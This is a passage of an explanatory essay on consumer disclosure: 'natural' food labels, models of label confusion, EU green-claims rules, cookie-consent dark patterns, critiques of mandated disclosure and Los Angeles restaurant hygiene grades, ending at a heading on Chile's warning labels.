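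Lawsuits over "natural" claims have continued in 2026. *For Your Consumption* (2026), a digest by the law firm Alston & Bird, counts 56 food and drink cases filed in January and February, 26 of them over natural-ingredient claims. In February a judge in California found radiocarbon tests insufficient to show that a "100% Natural" seltzer contained synthetic ingredients, but gave the plaintiffs a last chance to amend their complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polar Beverages Escapes Revived ‘100% Natural’ Deception Suit* (2026). Settlements set no precedent and rulings depend on the ingredient and the evidence, so fifteen years of litigation have not produced a standard that shoppers could learn.

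Stricter courts might not help. Lee imagines a court that punishes any seller whose "natural" product falls short of what a rational buyer expects from the word. Suppose products range evenly from 0% to 100% free of synthetic additives, and all of them carry the claim. Buyers expect 50%, so the court penalizes the lower half, and those sellers drop the word. The products that still carry it now average 75%, buyers raise their expectations to match, and the court penalizes everything below 75%. This continues until only a perfect product can safely use the word. Since hardly any product is perfect, the word disappears, and sellers lose a reason to improve their products. PepsiCo's snack business, for example, had reformulated more than 60 products to make them more natural, replacing one synthetic dye with beets, cabbage and carrots.

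Lee therefore recommends that courts dismiss cases in which the label misleads buyers only moderately. As evidence that companies were already using the word less, Lee cites market data showing that the share of new American foods with a "natural" claim fell from 30.4% in 2009 to 22.1% in early 2013. Fear of legal costs could explain that fall without any spiral in expectations. And the spiral was clearly not complete by 2018, when Americans were still spending heavily on "natural" food.

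### A label with an unknown standard

When a large sport utility vehicle carries a low-emission label, the car may be cleaner than it looks, or the label may be easy to get. A buyer who does not know the standard has to estimate the car's emissions and the label's strictness at the same time. In *Label Confusion*, Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2011) worked out how much information buyers lose as a result.

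In the model, a product's quality and the label's standard are both numbers between 0 and 1. A product qualifies for the label if its quality is at least as high as the standard. The firm knows both numbers. In the simplest case, the buyer knows only that each number is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, that the two are independent, and that every qualifying product carries the label.

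If buyers know that the standard is 0.5, they can infer that labeled products average 0.75 and unlabeled ones 0.25. If they do not know the standard, they should estimate 0.67 for a labeled product and 0.33 for an unlabeled one. Both estimates are closer to the middle because whether a product has the label is also evidence of how strict the standard is. More products meet a low standard than a high one, so a buyer who sees a label should lower their estimate of the standard from 0.5 to 0.33. Harbaugh and colleagues call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke that he would not join a club with standards low enough to admit him.

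They measure the loss with the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the buyer's estimate and the true quality. With no label, the best guess for every product is 0.5, and the error is 1/12. A label with a known standard halves the error, on average, to 1/24. With an unknown standard, the two possible estimates (2/3 and 1/3) each lie 1/6 from the midpoint, so the label reduces the error by 1/6 squared, or 1/36, to 1/18. A known standard would have reduced it by 1/24, so when buyers don't know the standard, the label loses a third of the information it could have given.

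Firms with bad reputations lose the most when buyers don't know a label's standard. Suppose buyers expect a firm's quality to be 0.2 on average (in this example, the probability density at quality q is 4(1 − q)³). If the firm earns a label with a known standard of 0.5, their estimate rises to 0.6. If they don't know the standard, it rises only to 0.33, and their estimate of the standard falls from 0.5 to 0.17. The firm loses most of the credit it should have received because buyers conclude that the label is easy to earn. Such a label therefore does little for a company that has become much better than its reputation, even though that company has the most to gain from certification.

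Certification also costs money, which makes a missing label hard to interpret. In the simplest case, a qualifying firm without a label loses 0.33 if buyers expect every qualifying firm to have one. If buyers expect no labels, a firm that gets one gains only 0.17. If certification costs 0.25 in the same units, it can therefore be stable for all qualifying firms to label their products or for none to. Unraveling depends on buyers treating a missing label as bad news, but here a missing label may only mean that labels never became common.

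### Many labels

More labels ought to help, because a firm could pick one that matches its quality. This is true if buyers know the standards. If they don't, a label proves only that the product met the easiest of them, even when the firm has in fact met the hardest. With n unknown standards, again independent and evenly spread, the expected quality of a labeled product is

(n + 3) ÷ (2(n + 2))

which falls toward 0.5, the average for all products. The other columns in the table follow from the same assumptions.

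| Unknown standards | Products that qualify for a label | Expected quality with a label | Expected quality without one | Reduction in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 67% | 0.63 | 0.25 | 38% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.57 | 0.14 | 31% |
| 10 | 91% | 0.54 | 0.08 | 21% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 3% |

A second label slightly increases what buyers learn overall, because the few products still without a label now look worse. With five or more labels, buyers know less than with one. But the penalty for having no label keeps growing, from 0.33 with one label to 0.46 with ten. In the extreme case, almost every firm pays for a label that carries almost no information.

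"Natural" is a harder case than the one in the model. Each maker can apply its own test and print the same word on the package, so shoppers cannot tell how many standards there are. A careful shopper should assume the product met a standard close to the easiest one.

Besides the even spread, the results depend on the assumptions that labels are pass-fail, certifiers never make mistakes, and quality is fixed. Because quality is fixed, the model leaves out any improvement that a label might encourage. The model also assumes that buyers cannot rank the labels by strictness. In practice, they may know that an environmental group runs one label and an industry group another, and guess that the first is stricter. Harbaugh and colleagues doubt that this helps much when labels look alike, as with the forest-product labels FSC, which belongs to an environmental organization, and SFI, which has industry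 backing.

Firms may also choose labels to exploit the confusion. A disreputable firm wants the label that a respected competitor uses, and the competitor doesn't want to share it. Shoppers therefore cannot reliably infer what a label means from which firms use it.

### Remedies

Harbaugh and colleagues suggest either making one label mandatory, so that every firm must disclose whether it meets that standard, or making one label "focal", so that buyers expect to see it on any product that qualifies. Industry or government can make a label focal with a "look for the label" campaign. A focal label helps even if buyers never learn its exact standard, because its absence becomes informative and a firm can no longer use an easier label to conceal that it didn't qualify. If enough firms sell the product, buyers can also judge how hard the standard is from the share of products that meet it. The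 same reasoning applies wherever readers can see that someone has met a standard but not how demanding it was, including the safety frameworks in which AI developers set their own thresholds.

Another remedy is to rank the labels, as with the gold and silver ratings for green buildings, or to teach people what each one means, though teaching has risks. Heyes, Kapur and colleagues (2018), in *But What Does it Mean?*, modelled shoppers who can spend effort to learn which of two green labels is stricter. Informed shoppers change the prices that firms charge everybody, and in some plausible cases making the labels easier to learn about increases total environmental damage.

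*Beyond Nutrition and Organic Labels* (Kuchler, Greene and colleagues, 2017) reviewed five kinds of American food label and concluded that a single federal standard does not by itself improve understanding. The organic seal is about as close to a focal label as American food has, yet shoppers still confuse it with "natural".

### Counting ecolabels

Environmental labels are the obvious test because there are so many. Harbaugh and colleagues found 363 schemes on one tracking website, more than 100 of them for food. *A Review of Eco-labels and their Economic Impact* (Yokessa and Marette, 2019) reports that that count had reached 463 by 2018, across 25 industries. It also reports that ecolabeled goods often have less than 5% of their market, and sometimes less than 1%.

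Low adoption fits the model, in which firms can settle into not labeling once standards multiply. It also fits a simpler explanation, that greener products cost more and few people will pay the difference. The exceptions, the dolphin-safe label on tuna and the Nordic Swan on detergents and toilet paper, are more informative. Both spread widely, and shoppers in their markets had come to expect them.

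The raw counts exaggerate the problem, because no buyer faces labels from 25 industries and dozens of countries at once. Buyers also understand some labels well. Heyes and colleagues cite a 1995 Dutch test of people who recognized various labels. The share who understood the standard at least adequately ranged from 9% to 91%, depending on the label.

The prices people offer fit the model less well. In the model, buyers discount a label when they do not know its standard, so a label that carried no information should earn no premium. Yet in most of the experiments that Yokessa and Marette list, people would pay more for food with an ecolabel. Those experiments show participants a few labels at a time, which makes each look more distinctive than it would in a shop. Still, the research on "natural" points the same way. Many real buyers seem to assume that a label has a demanding standard when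 they do not know what the standard is, so sellers can profit from the confusion.

### The EU's restrictions on green claims

European Union Directive 2024/825, which has applied since September 27, 2026, bans generic environmental claims such as "eco-friendly" or "green" unless the seller can demonstrate recognized excellent environmental performance, for example by meeting the EU Ecolabel standard. Companies may still make specific claims, such as the share of renewable energy they used to produce a package. The directive also bans sustainability labels unless a public authority established them or they are based on a certification scheme that is open to all sellers and independently monitored. It prohibits firms from calling a product climate-neutral on the basis of carbon offsets. These rules cover the word "natural" on food only where it suggests an environmental benefit.

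In the model, the law's effect depends on whether it removes the easiest standards. If regulators outlawed every label with a standard below 0.4, labeled products would average at least 0.7, however many labels remained. The directive sets such a floor for generic words, which only excellent performers may use. For logos, it requires independent checks but doesn't specify how strict the standard must be, so a certified scheme with an easy standard can stay on the market. Shoppers should therefore see fewer meaningless labels, but they may be no better at telling a strict label from a lenient one.

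The proposed Green Claims Directive would have required firms to have specific environmental claims independently verified before using them. Negotiations stopped in June 2025 after the European Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal. As a result, national authorities and courts are left to judge most specific claims after they appear. By early December 2026, the directive on generic claims had applied for only ten weeks, too short to measure how many labels firms have dropped or whether shoppers understand the remaining ones better.

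## Cookie consent and privacy notices that people click through

Clicking "accept" on a cookie notice gives companies legal permission to track the person who clicked. Reading a food label doesn't commit a shopper to anything, although a shopper who misreads it may waste some money. The website also designs the cookie notice itself, and it profits when people accept.

A cookie is a small piece of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser and reads back later. Online shops use cookies to remember what is in a basket, and advertising companies use them to track people across websites. If a company has code on a news site, a shoe shop and a health forum, it can read the same cookie on all three and work out that one person visited them. Visitors can't see this happening, so a website's treatment of their data is a credence quality, like a farmer's use of pesticides.

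### What European law requires

The EU's ePrivacy Directive, as amended in 2009, requires a website to get consent before it stores anything on a visitor's device or reads anything from it, unless this is strictly necessary to provide a service the visitor asked for, such as a login or a shopping basket. In May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) raised the standard for consent. Visitors must give it freely, for specific purposes, knowing what they are agreeing to, and through a clear action. Scrolling down the page doesn't count, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked doesn't either. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) explains that regulators also expect "reject" to be as easy to reach as "accept", and that the website has to be able to prove it obtained consent.

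*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports that 62% of popular European websites displayed a cookie notice after the GDPR took effect, up from 46% in January 2018. Many website owners use software from specialist consent vendors such as OneTrust and Cookiebot. The software checks whether a visitor has already answered, shows a notice if not, stores the answer and passes it to the advertising companies whose code runs on the page. The vendors' customers are the websites, and those funded by targeted advertising earn more when visitors accept. Vendors therefore have a reason to offer designs that produce acceptance, much as organic certifiers have a reason to be lenient with the farms that pay them.

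### More than anyone can read

Nouwens and colleagues examined cookie notices on British sites in 2019. Among the notices that listed the companies receiving a visitor's data, the median number of companies was 315. Where notices described these companies, the descriptions averaged 7,985 words, so a visitor who read them before using the site would have spent about 32 minutes.

In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, the law professor Ben-Shahar (2014) distinguishes the overload problem, in which one disclosure contains too much, from the accumulation problem, in which people face too many disclosures, however good each one is. Shortening a privacy notice helps with overload but does little about accumulation, because the next website has a notice too.

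Ben-Shahar and Schneider use American mortgages to show how disclosures accumulate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau merged two confusing federal loan forms into one, hired a research company to test several versions, and produced a much clearer document. But it tested the form on people who were reading only that form, while a mortgage borrower may receive as many as fifty disclosures, on subjects such as tax, appraisal, privacy and escrow, totaling more than a hundred pages. The Bureau had no power to remove the other disclosures, which different agencies, legislatures and courts had required. Ben-Shahar and Schneider compare attention to a common pasture that each new mandate depletes a little more. They conclude that mandated disclosure as a whole cannot be repaired. The accumulation problem is real even if that verdict is too harsh.

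For privacy policies, the longer documents to which cookie notices usually link, there is a well-known estimate of the total. In 2008 McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, asked what would happen if every American internet user read the policy of each website they visited once a year. Their formula is

total time = number of users × time to read one policy × number of different sites each user visits in a year

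Techdirt's *To Read All Of The Privacy Policies You Encounter* (2012) reports that privacy policies on the 75 most popular websites ranged from 144 to 7,669 words, with a median of about 2,500. At 250 words a minute, a typical policy takes ten minutes to read. The average user visited an estimated 1,462 sites a year, according to the ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?*, so reading the policy on each one would take about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day.

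Even skimming privacy policies would take a person 154 hours a year, according to McDonald and Cranor, who timed 212 people as they skimmed policies and answered simple questions about them. They also estimated that reading the policies would cost the country about $781 billion a year, counting leisure time at a quarter of the average wage and working time at twice the wage.

These totals depend most on the number of sites a person visits, which is uncertain. McDonald and Cranor's lower bound of 119 sites a year would cut the reading to about 20 hours. That is still far more than most people would spend, and it doesn't include time to compare one site's policy with another's. The estimate also leaves out intermediaries, who could read the policies once on everyone's behalf. They could do the same with AI system cards, some of which run past 200 pages.

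Privacy seals were an early attempt to spare visitors from reading privacy policies. A firm called TRUSTe certified websites' policies, so visitors could look for its logo instead. McDonald and Cranor cite a study which found that companies with the seal typically had less protective policies than companies without it. If that was right, the seal was a reason to trust a company's policy less.

Defenders of fine print can reply that a minority of careful buyers may be enough to keep sellers' terms decent, just as it can be enough to change a recipe. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tested whether that minority exists by tracking the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the license agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Making the agreements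 easier to find did not raise readership significantly, Marotta-Wurgler told NYU Law Magazine.

Software license terms are harder to disclose usefully than the contents of a food. A shopper who cares about trans fat needs one number, while a license reader has to understand several pages of legal text and guess which clause will matter. The result also applies only to ordinary buyers, and intermediaries may still read the terms.

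### How design decides the answer

People who don't read a notice may still answer it, and their answer then depends heavily on how the website presents the choice. Utz and colleagues showed this on a working German e-commerce site between November 2018 and March 2019. They assigned 82,890 visitors in turn to different versions of the notice, so that the groups were comparable.

When the cookie notice was a box in the bottom left corner of the page, 37.1% of visitors responded to it, compared with only 2.9% when it was a thin bar across the top. The researchers think more people responded to the box because it covered what they were trying to read.

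They then kept the notice in the corner and varied the choices. Some visitors saw a list of cookie categories, such as analytics and marketing, with every optional box empty. Others saw the same list with every box already ticked. In both versions a visitor could press "submit" without touching the boxes. The table gives the share who accepted everything, among those who accepted or declined everything. For comparison, the second row gives figures from the vendor Cookiebot's own records of about 2,000 websites.

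| Where | Accepted all, boxes empty | Accepted all, boxes pre-ticked |
|---|---|---|
| German e-commerce site | 0.16% of 1,239 people | 83.55% of 1,380 people |
| Cookiebot's client sites | 5.59% of 1.1 million decisions | 98.84% of 2.0 million decisions |

On the German site, 0.16% amounts to two people. The Cookiebot figures are weaker evidence of cause, because Cookiebot's clients chose their own designs and may have had different kinds of visitors. But the pattern across 3 million decisions is the same as in the experiment.

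Someone who presses "submit" on a cookie notice may only want to clear the screen, whether the boxes are ticked or empty, so near-universal refusal with empty boxes doesn't show that almost everybody wants privacy or that almost nobody objects to refusing cookies. When Utz and colleagues offered equally prominent "accept" and "decline" buttons, more people accepted than declined. The same population therefore looks nearly unanimous for tracking, nearly unanimous against it, or divided, depending on how the form is designed.

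Few visitors thought long about their choice. The median person answered the simpler notices in four or five seconds and the longer ones in seven or eight. Of 61 people who clicked and also filled in a survey, 44 said that the notice annoyed them and 16 thought the site would not work unless they clicked. Asked what "decline" would do, 28 of 94 people expected to lose access to the website, and 12 expected the site to carry on as if they had accepted. The survey respondents were a tiny, self-selected share of the visitors, so these proportions are only suggestive.

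Pre-ticked boxes were clearly illegal by 2019, so the placement of the reject button is now the more important question. Nouwens and colleagues tested this with 40 people in the United States, where European notices would not interfere. Participants installed a browser extension that showed a consent notice on every fourth page they visited, in eight designs, and the researchers asked them to answer according to their real preferences. Removing "reject all" from the first screen but keeping it on the second raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points.

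In 93.1% of cases, people did not go past the first screen, and only 17 of 1,280 answers expressed consent to a particular selection of purposes or companies, which is the specific consent that the GDPR has in mind. But adding a list of the companies that would receive the data to the first screen cut acceptance by 20 points, and adding a list of purposes cut it by 9. People may have learned something from the names. The crowded screen may also have made them suspicious, since about two-thirds of the time they did not scroll through the lists.

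Forty people is a small sample, and most were young, well educated and on a university mailing list. A larger French experiment supports the result. *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova et al., 2024) tested six designs on 3,947 people and found that highlighting the decline option substantially affected their choices. The first notice people saw also influenced how they answered later, neutral ones. A website that hides its reject button may therefore make people more likely to accept cookies on other sites too.

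### How many notices meet the law's conditions

A dark pattern is a design that steers people toward a choice they might not otherwise make. To find out how common such designs were, Nouwens and colleagues wrote a program that visited the 10,000 most popular websites in the United Kingdom in September 2019 and collected 680 notices from five leading consent vendors. They then checked three conditions that a program can test: the visitor must agree through a positive action, rejecting everything must take no more clicks than accepting everything, and optional boxes must start unticked.

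Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. About a third treated actions such as scrolling or simply arriving at the page as consent. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere, and 56.2% had pre-ticked boxes. The true rate of compliance was probably lower than 11.8%, because the program could not check whether the text was clear or whether a bright "accept" button made a gray "reject" one easy to miss. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes a manual check of 300 news outlets' notices, 297 of which used dark patterns.

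The choice of vendor made a large difference. Of the sites using Quantcast, 26.2% met the three conditions, while none of the 83 sites using Crownpeak did. Some vendors' setup tools still let a website count scrolling as consent even after its owner had indicated that the notice was for EU visitors.

Nouwens and three co-authors repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (2025), which examined 254,148 websites across 31 European countries. Two-thirds displayed a consent notice, but only 15% were minimally compliant, mostly because the others lacked a reject option. The rise from 11.8% to 15% is not evidence of progress, since the earlier study covered one country and five vendors, but most notices were still not minimally compliant seven years after the GDPR took effect. The researchers found little evidence that regulators' guidance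 or fines had changed compliance, whereas the choice of vendor explained 18% of the variation.

### What a consent rate is evidence of

Quantcast once publicized that more than 90% of users had agreed to data processing, across a billion decisions. This rate is weak evidence of what users prefer, because a notice with a hidden reject button gets acceptances both from people who want tracking and from people who don't.

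GDPRLocal's *Cookie Banner Reform Where the EU Digital Omnibus Debate Stands* reports an estimate by noyb, an Austrian privacy group, that only 3% to 10% of users actively want companies to track them. Noyb campaigns against tracking, so its estimate may be low. Even at 10%, if 90% of visitors accepted tracking, including everyone who wanted it, one acceptance in nine would come from someone who wanted to be tracked. At 3%, it would be one in thirty.

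Nouwens and colleagues came closer to measuring the gap between people's consent choices and their preferences by showing participants a chart of their own answers and asking whether these matched their ideal settings. They describe the responses as mostly negative, but 16 people agreed at least somewhat that their answers matched and 11 disagreed. Those who felt a mismatch most often blamed the notices for interrupting them too often or seeming to leave no choice but to accept. Some did not know their ideal settings, which complicates any attempt to infer preferences from clicks.

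The consent rate is still useful to the website. The GDPR requires proof of consent, and the vendor's database stores an answer for each visitor that the site can show to a regulator or an advertising partner. The record shows that somebody clicked, but not what they understood or wanted, and sometimes it doesn't even prove the click. In research that Nouwens and colleagues cite, 12.3% of 1,426 sites sent advertisers a consent signal before the visitor had made any choice.

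The law behind these notices is meant to inform people, but visitors learn very little from them. The notices do protect the companies that display them, which helps explain why companies keep displaying notices that almost nobody reads.

### What the notices have achieved

The consent record offers limited protection, because consent obtained through an unlawful design is invalid. The rule has also made a hidden practice much easier to police, because anyone can inspect the design. A regulator who suspects a cookie notice can open the website and count the clicks, without having to send out an inspector as they would for an organic farm.

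In January 2022 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, announced a €150 million fine against Google because refusing cookies took several clicks while accepting them took one. Google added a "reject all" button to its European notices later in 2022. *Cookiescanner* (2023), which presents a tool for checking notices automatically, cites the case as an example of a refusal option that visitors could find only after the first screen. In September 2025 the CNIL fined Google another €325 million, partly for setting advertising cookies without valid consent when people created accounts, and fined the clothing retailer Shein €150 million over its cookies.

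The experiments suggest that a visible reject button changes what many people do. A shift of 20 percentage points would be large for any consumer disclosure, and visitors can benefit from the button without reading anything. This can be true even if fines made little difference, as the 2025 study found, because fines fall on a few very large companies whose notices many people see, while a survey of 254,148 sites gives Google the same weight as a local newspaper. For smaller sites, regulating the consent vendors, as Nouwens and colleagues proposed in 2020, may be more effective, since a change to one vendor's software could correct thousands of notices at once.

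The lists of advertising partners were meant for visitors, but they have also been useful to researchers, who could report a median of 315 companies per notice only because the notices named them. Evidence on whether the GDPR reduced tracking is mixed. Utz and colleagues note that the number of outside services on European websites barely changed when the law took effect. Nouwens and colleagues review other work that found some decline in trackers, mainly on privately run sites, though 90% of the popular sites in one study still used cookies that could identify individual users. The law has made tracking more visible and somewhat easier to refuse, but tracking is still common.

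### The Digital Omnibus and signals from the browser

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a broad revision of EU data law. Article 88a would have moved the cookie rules for personal data into the GDPR. Article 88b would have reduced the accumulation of consent requests by letting people state their wishes through a browser setting, which websites would have had to obey instead of asking. Large browser makers would have had four years to provide the setting. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, explains that users would still have managed their choices website by website, without a single refusal for the whole web, and that news organizations could have kept asking because the Commission did not want to endanger their advertising income.

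The exemption did not satisfy the media industry. Bertelsmann's *Digital Omnibus*, a position paper by the German media group, argued that the articles threatened the funding of digital media and could strengthen or create digital gatekeepers at the expense of European companies. The worry about gatekeepers has some basis, because browser makers design the setting and Google makes the most widely used browser. But Google also opposed the change, according to noyb, whose founder, Max Schrems, accused the tracking industry of fearing a system in which people could simply say no.

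The member states' governments agreed their position in the Council of the EU on October 21, 2026, and deleted both articles. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), they would instead keep the cookie rule in the ePrivacy Directive, with a clearer list of six purposes that need no consent. These include a site's own anonymous visitor statistics, security, and measuring advertisements chosen only to fit the page they appear on. Sites would have to let visitors refuse with one click. After a refusal, a site could not ask again for the same purpose for at least four months, compared with six in the Commission's version.

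None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has not yet adopted its position, and members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Cornelißen expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which it must negotiate a common text with the Council. If the Council's version passes, member states would have 24 months to write it into national law. It would reduce the number of notices and remove their most common fault, the missing reject button, but websites could ask people who refuse for consent again after four months.

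Browser signals have a poor record when companies are free to ignore them. Some browsers introduced a "Do Not Track" setting more than 15 years ago, and the advertising industry ignored it. An earlier system called P3P let browsers read privacy policies written in a standard code, but few websites adopted it, and no law required browser makers to support it. Germany more recently created a legal framework for services that manage consent for users, but it did not require websites to follow the services' instructions. Dachwitz reports that the federal data protection commissioner had certified only one such service by June 2026.

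California already has a binding browser signal. Companies covered by its privacy law must treat the signal as a request not to sell or share the user's data, and in 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims that included ignoring such signals. From January 2027 another California law will require browser makers to offer the setting. Companies in California may generally track adults until they object, which is the opposite of Europe's default. In the German experiment the default determined nearly every answer on one website, and a default built into a browser could do the same on every site its users visit.

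## How sellers respond when a figure must be published

Cookie notices fit Ben-Shahar and Schneider's view that mandated disclosure, from loan forms to medical consent, does not work at all. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, a summary of their 2014 book in The Regulatory Review, they list decades of attempts with charts, scores, guidelines and shorter forms, and write that "if disclosure could work, it would be working by now."

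Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that mandatory disclosure fails because its premise is wrong. People who need a disclosure because they lack expertise are, for the same reason, unlikely to use it well. Readers also distort information in many ways, so a design that corrects one error can cause another. Nor do they think intermediaries justify a mandate, since experts can advise the public without one. They see no need to replace disclosure, because it doesn't work. Their point about intermediaries is too strong, since researchers have made use of the partner lists in cookie notices.

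### Compelled disclaimers

Experiments on disclaimers, which governments make sellers add to their advertisements, seem to support this pessimism. Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, reviewed 18 experiments on such messages. They report that the messages increased confusion in all 18 and were useless or harmful in the 15 that examined perceptions, attitudes or decisions. In one experiment, male high school students who saw a sign forbidding them to dive into shallow water were more likely to dive than students who saw no sign.

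Green and Armstrong also ran an experiment for a court case about a Florida rule. Any licensed dentist in the state could fit implants, but a dentist who advertised a credential from the American Academy of Implant Dentistry had to add that the state dental board and the American Dental Association did not recognize the academy as a specialty accrediting body. In shopping malls, 317 people saw advertisements for two dentists, only one of whom listed implant credentials, and said which they would recommend to a friend. The share who chose the dentist with no credentials was 13% without a disclaimer and 21% with Florida's. Some readers seem to have taken the disclaimer about the academy's status as a comment on the dentist's skill. But these two groups had only 112 and 100 people, so chance could account for the gap.

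The review is also more negative than some of the studies it covers. When a drug company had to state that two similarly named firms were unconnected, the share of doctors and pharmacists who got this wrong fell from 58% to 46%. A notice stating that the firms *were* connected reduced the error even more, which suggests that few people read either notice closely. Green and Armstrong also cite a pooled analysis of 15 studies in which warnings raised compliance by an average of 15.7%, although in a third of the comparisons they had no effect or made behavior less safe. They present these as warnings that sellers have their own reasons to give. But people who read a warning on a bottle rarely know whether a law required it, so it is hard to see why only compulsory warnings would fail.

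### Craswell's reply

Craswell agrees with about 85% of what Ben-Shahar and Schneider say, but not with how they use their evidence. They describe disclosure as a series of steps: lawmakers must pick the right problem and the right facts, and buyers must then find, understand, remember and correctly apply the information. They cite studies showing that most people fail at least one step. Craswell replies that each step can succeed in part. If only 16% of Medicare patients know enough to choose between two kinds of health plan, Ben-Shahar and Schneider see a failure, but the disclosure may have informed that 16%. Neither conclusion is well supported unless someone also measured what people knew without the disclosure.

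A disclosure can also correct one mistake and cause another. The delivery company UPS once advertised, truthfully, that it charged less than Federal Express for delivery by 10:30 the next morning. In a test, 37% of viewers wrongly concluded that UPS was also cheaper for delivery by 5:00 in the afternoon. A disclaimer cut that share to 29%, but it also cut the share who understood the morning price from 47% to 33%. Whether the disclaimer succeeded depends on how harmful each mistake would be.

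Surveys of readers also don't measure how products change. Few drivers know how the government tests fuel economy, but a carmaker still has a reason to improve its rating if buyers notice that one car's number is higher than another's. Craswell gives a food example, salad dressing. Makers of low-fat dressings had often advertised their fat content voluntarily, and high-fat dressings were slowly losing market share. The decline became much steeper in 1994, when nutrition labels became compulsory. If buyers had already taken a missing fat figure as a bad sign, as the unraveling argument assumes, the labels should have changed little. Craswell counts the steeper decline as a dynamic effect, but shoppers may just have switched between existing dressings, which is a static effect by Craswell's own definition.

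In *TMI?*, a review of the 2014 book, Bubb concludes that regulators should test which disclosures work instead of presuming against all of them. For years, the restaurant hygiene grade was the best-known success in such tests.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county reacted within a month, and from January 16, 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant they visited a card for its window. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C, while a lower score appeared as a number. Inspectors started at 100 and deducted points for each fault, including five for food at the wrong temperature, three for evidence of cockroaches and two for a dirty toilet, so a restaurant whose only faults were cockroaches and a dirty toilet scored 95 and could display an A.

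Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined the county's inspection records with sales tax data and hospital admissions. Where cities made the cards compulsory, hygiene scores rose by an average of 4.4 points, or 5.3%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its score. With compulsory cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by less than 1% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C.

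Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. Jin and Leslie found signs of leniency. Before the cards, the distribution of scores was smooth, but afterward it had a sharp spike at 90. Inspectors most likely overlooked a fault when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. To test whether kitchens had also improved, Jin and Leslie compared hospital admissions for food-related illness with admissions for other digestive disorders, in Los Angeles and in the rest of California. They estimated that compulsory grading had reduced food-related admissions by 20%.

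*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after Jin and Leslie published this result. Officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates the paper identifies.

The three researchers had believed the result themselves. They were planning a randomized trial of grading in Seattle and the surrounding county when they realized that hospital admissions fluctuate too much to reveal even a 20% fall reliably. They extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and added the illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law, to see why Los Angeles had been different.

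The longer record showed that a salmonella epidemic, apparently caused mainly by contamination at one large egg ranch, had struck Southern California in the mid-1990s. Cases were already falling across the region before the first Los Angeles restaurant got a grade card. In 1998 the reported salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied Jin and Leslie's statistical model to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading policy, they found the same apparent benefit as in Los Angeles. When they compared Los Angeles with its neighbors and let food-related and other digestive illnesses follow separate trends, the effect disappeared.

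In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but accept that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the grades may also have improved hygiene in neighboring counties. Spillover is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the decline began years before the grades and Orange County's rate fell twice as fast as Los Angeles's in 1998. Ho and colleagues also tested for this spillover and found none.

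The reanalysis did not examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those still stand. Diners responded to the cards, and restaurants got better grades. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A rose from 58% when the program began to 83% by 2003. But without the hospital result, there is little evidence of how much of this improvement came from better hygiene rather than changes in how inspectors scored restaurants.

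### Inflated and inconsistent grades elsewhere

Ho had already found serious problems in other cities. *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), his study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A. Craswell puts the share at 99%. Even if the other 1% were all among the city's dirtiest tenth, a restaurant with an A would still have about a 9% chance of being in that tenth, compared with 10% for a restaurant chosen at random.

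New York's scores varied more, but a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean the restaurant would be later. Inspectors had wide discretion in scoring faults, and a restaurant with a low first score could ask for another visit and publish only the second result. Ho found no discernible fall in foodborne illness after the city introduced letter grades in 2010.

Craswell points out that most of these problems would also undermine direct regulation. If inspectors score kitchens almost at random, a rule that closes low-scoring restaurants will close the wrong ones. But publishing the grades created its own problem, because inspectors spent time settling grade disputes instead of focusing on more hazardous restaurants. Ho also argues that cities should release detailed inspection records so that intermediaries can check how well the inspections work.

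Presentation can affect how diners respond to hygiene scores even when the scores stay the same. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports on work with San Francisco and the review website Yelp, which showed diners the scores while they were choosing a restaurant. Posting the scores reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with others, and adding a plain alert to the worst ones reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were less likely to receive a second one. Their kitchens may have become cleaner, but the measure again comes from inspectors' scores.

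### Chile's warning labels

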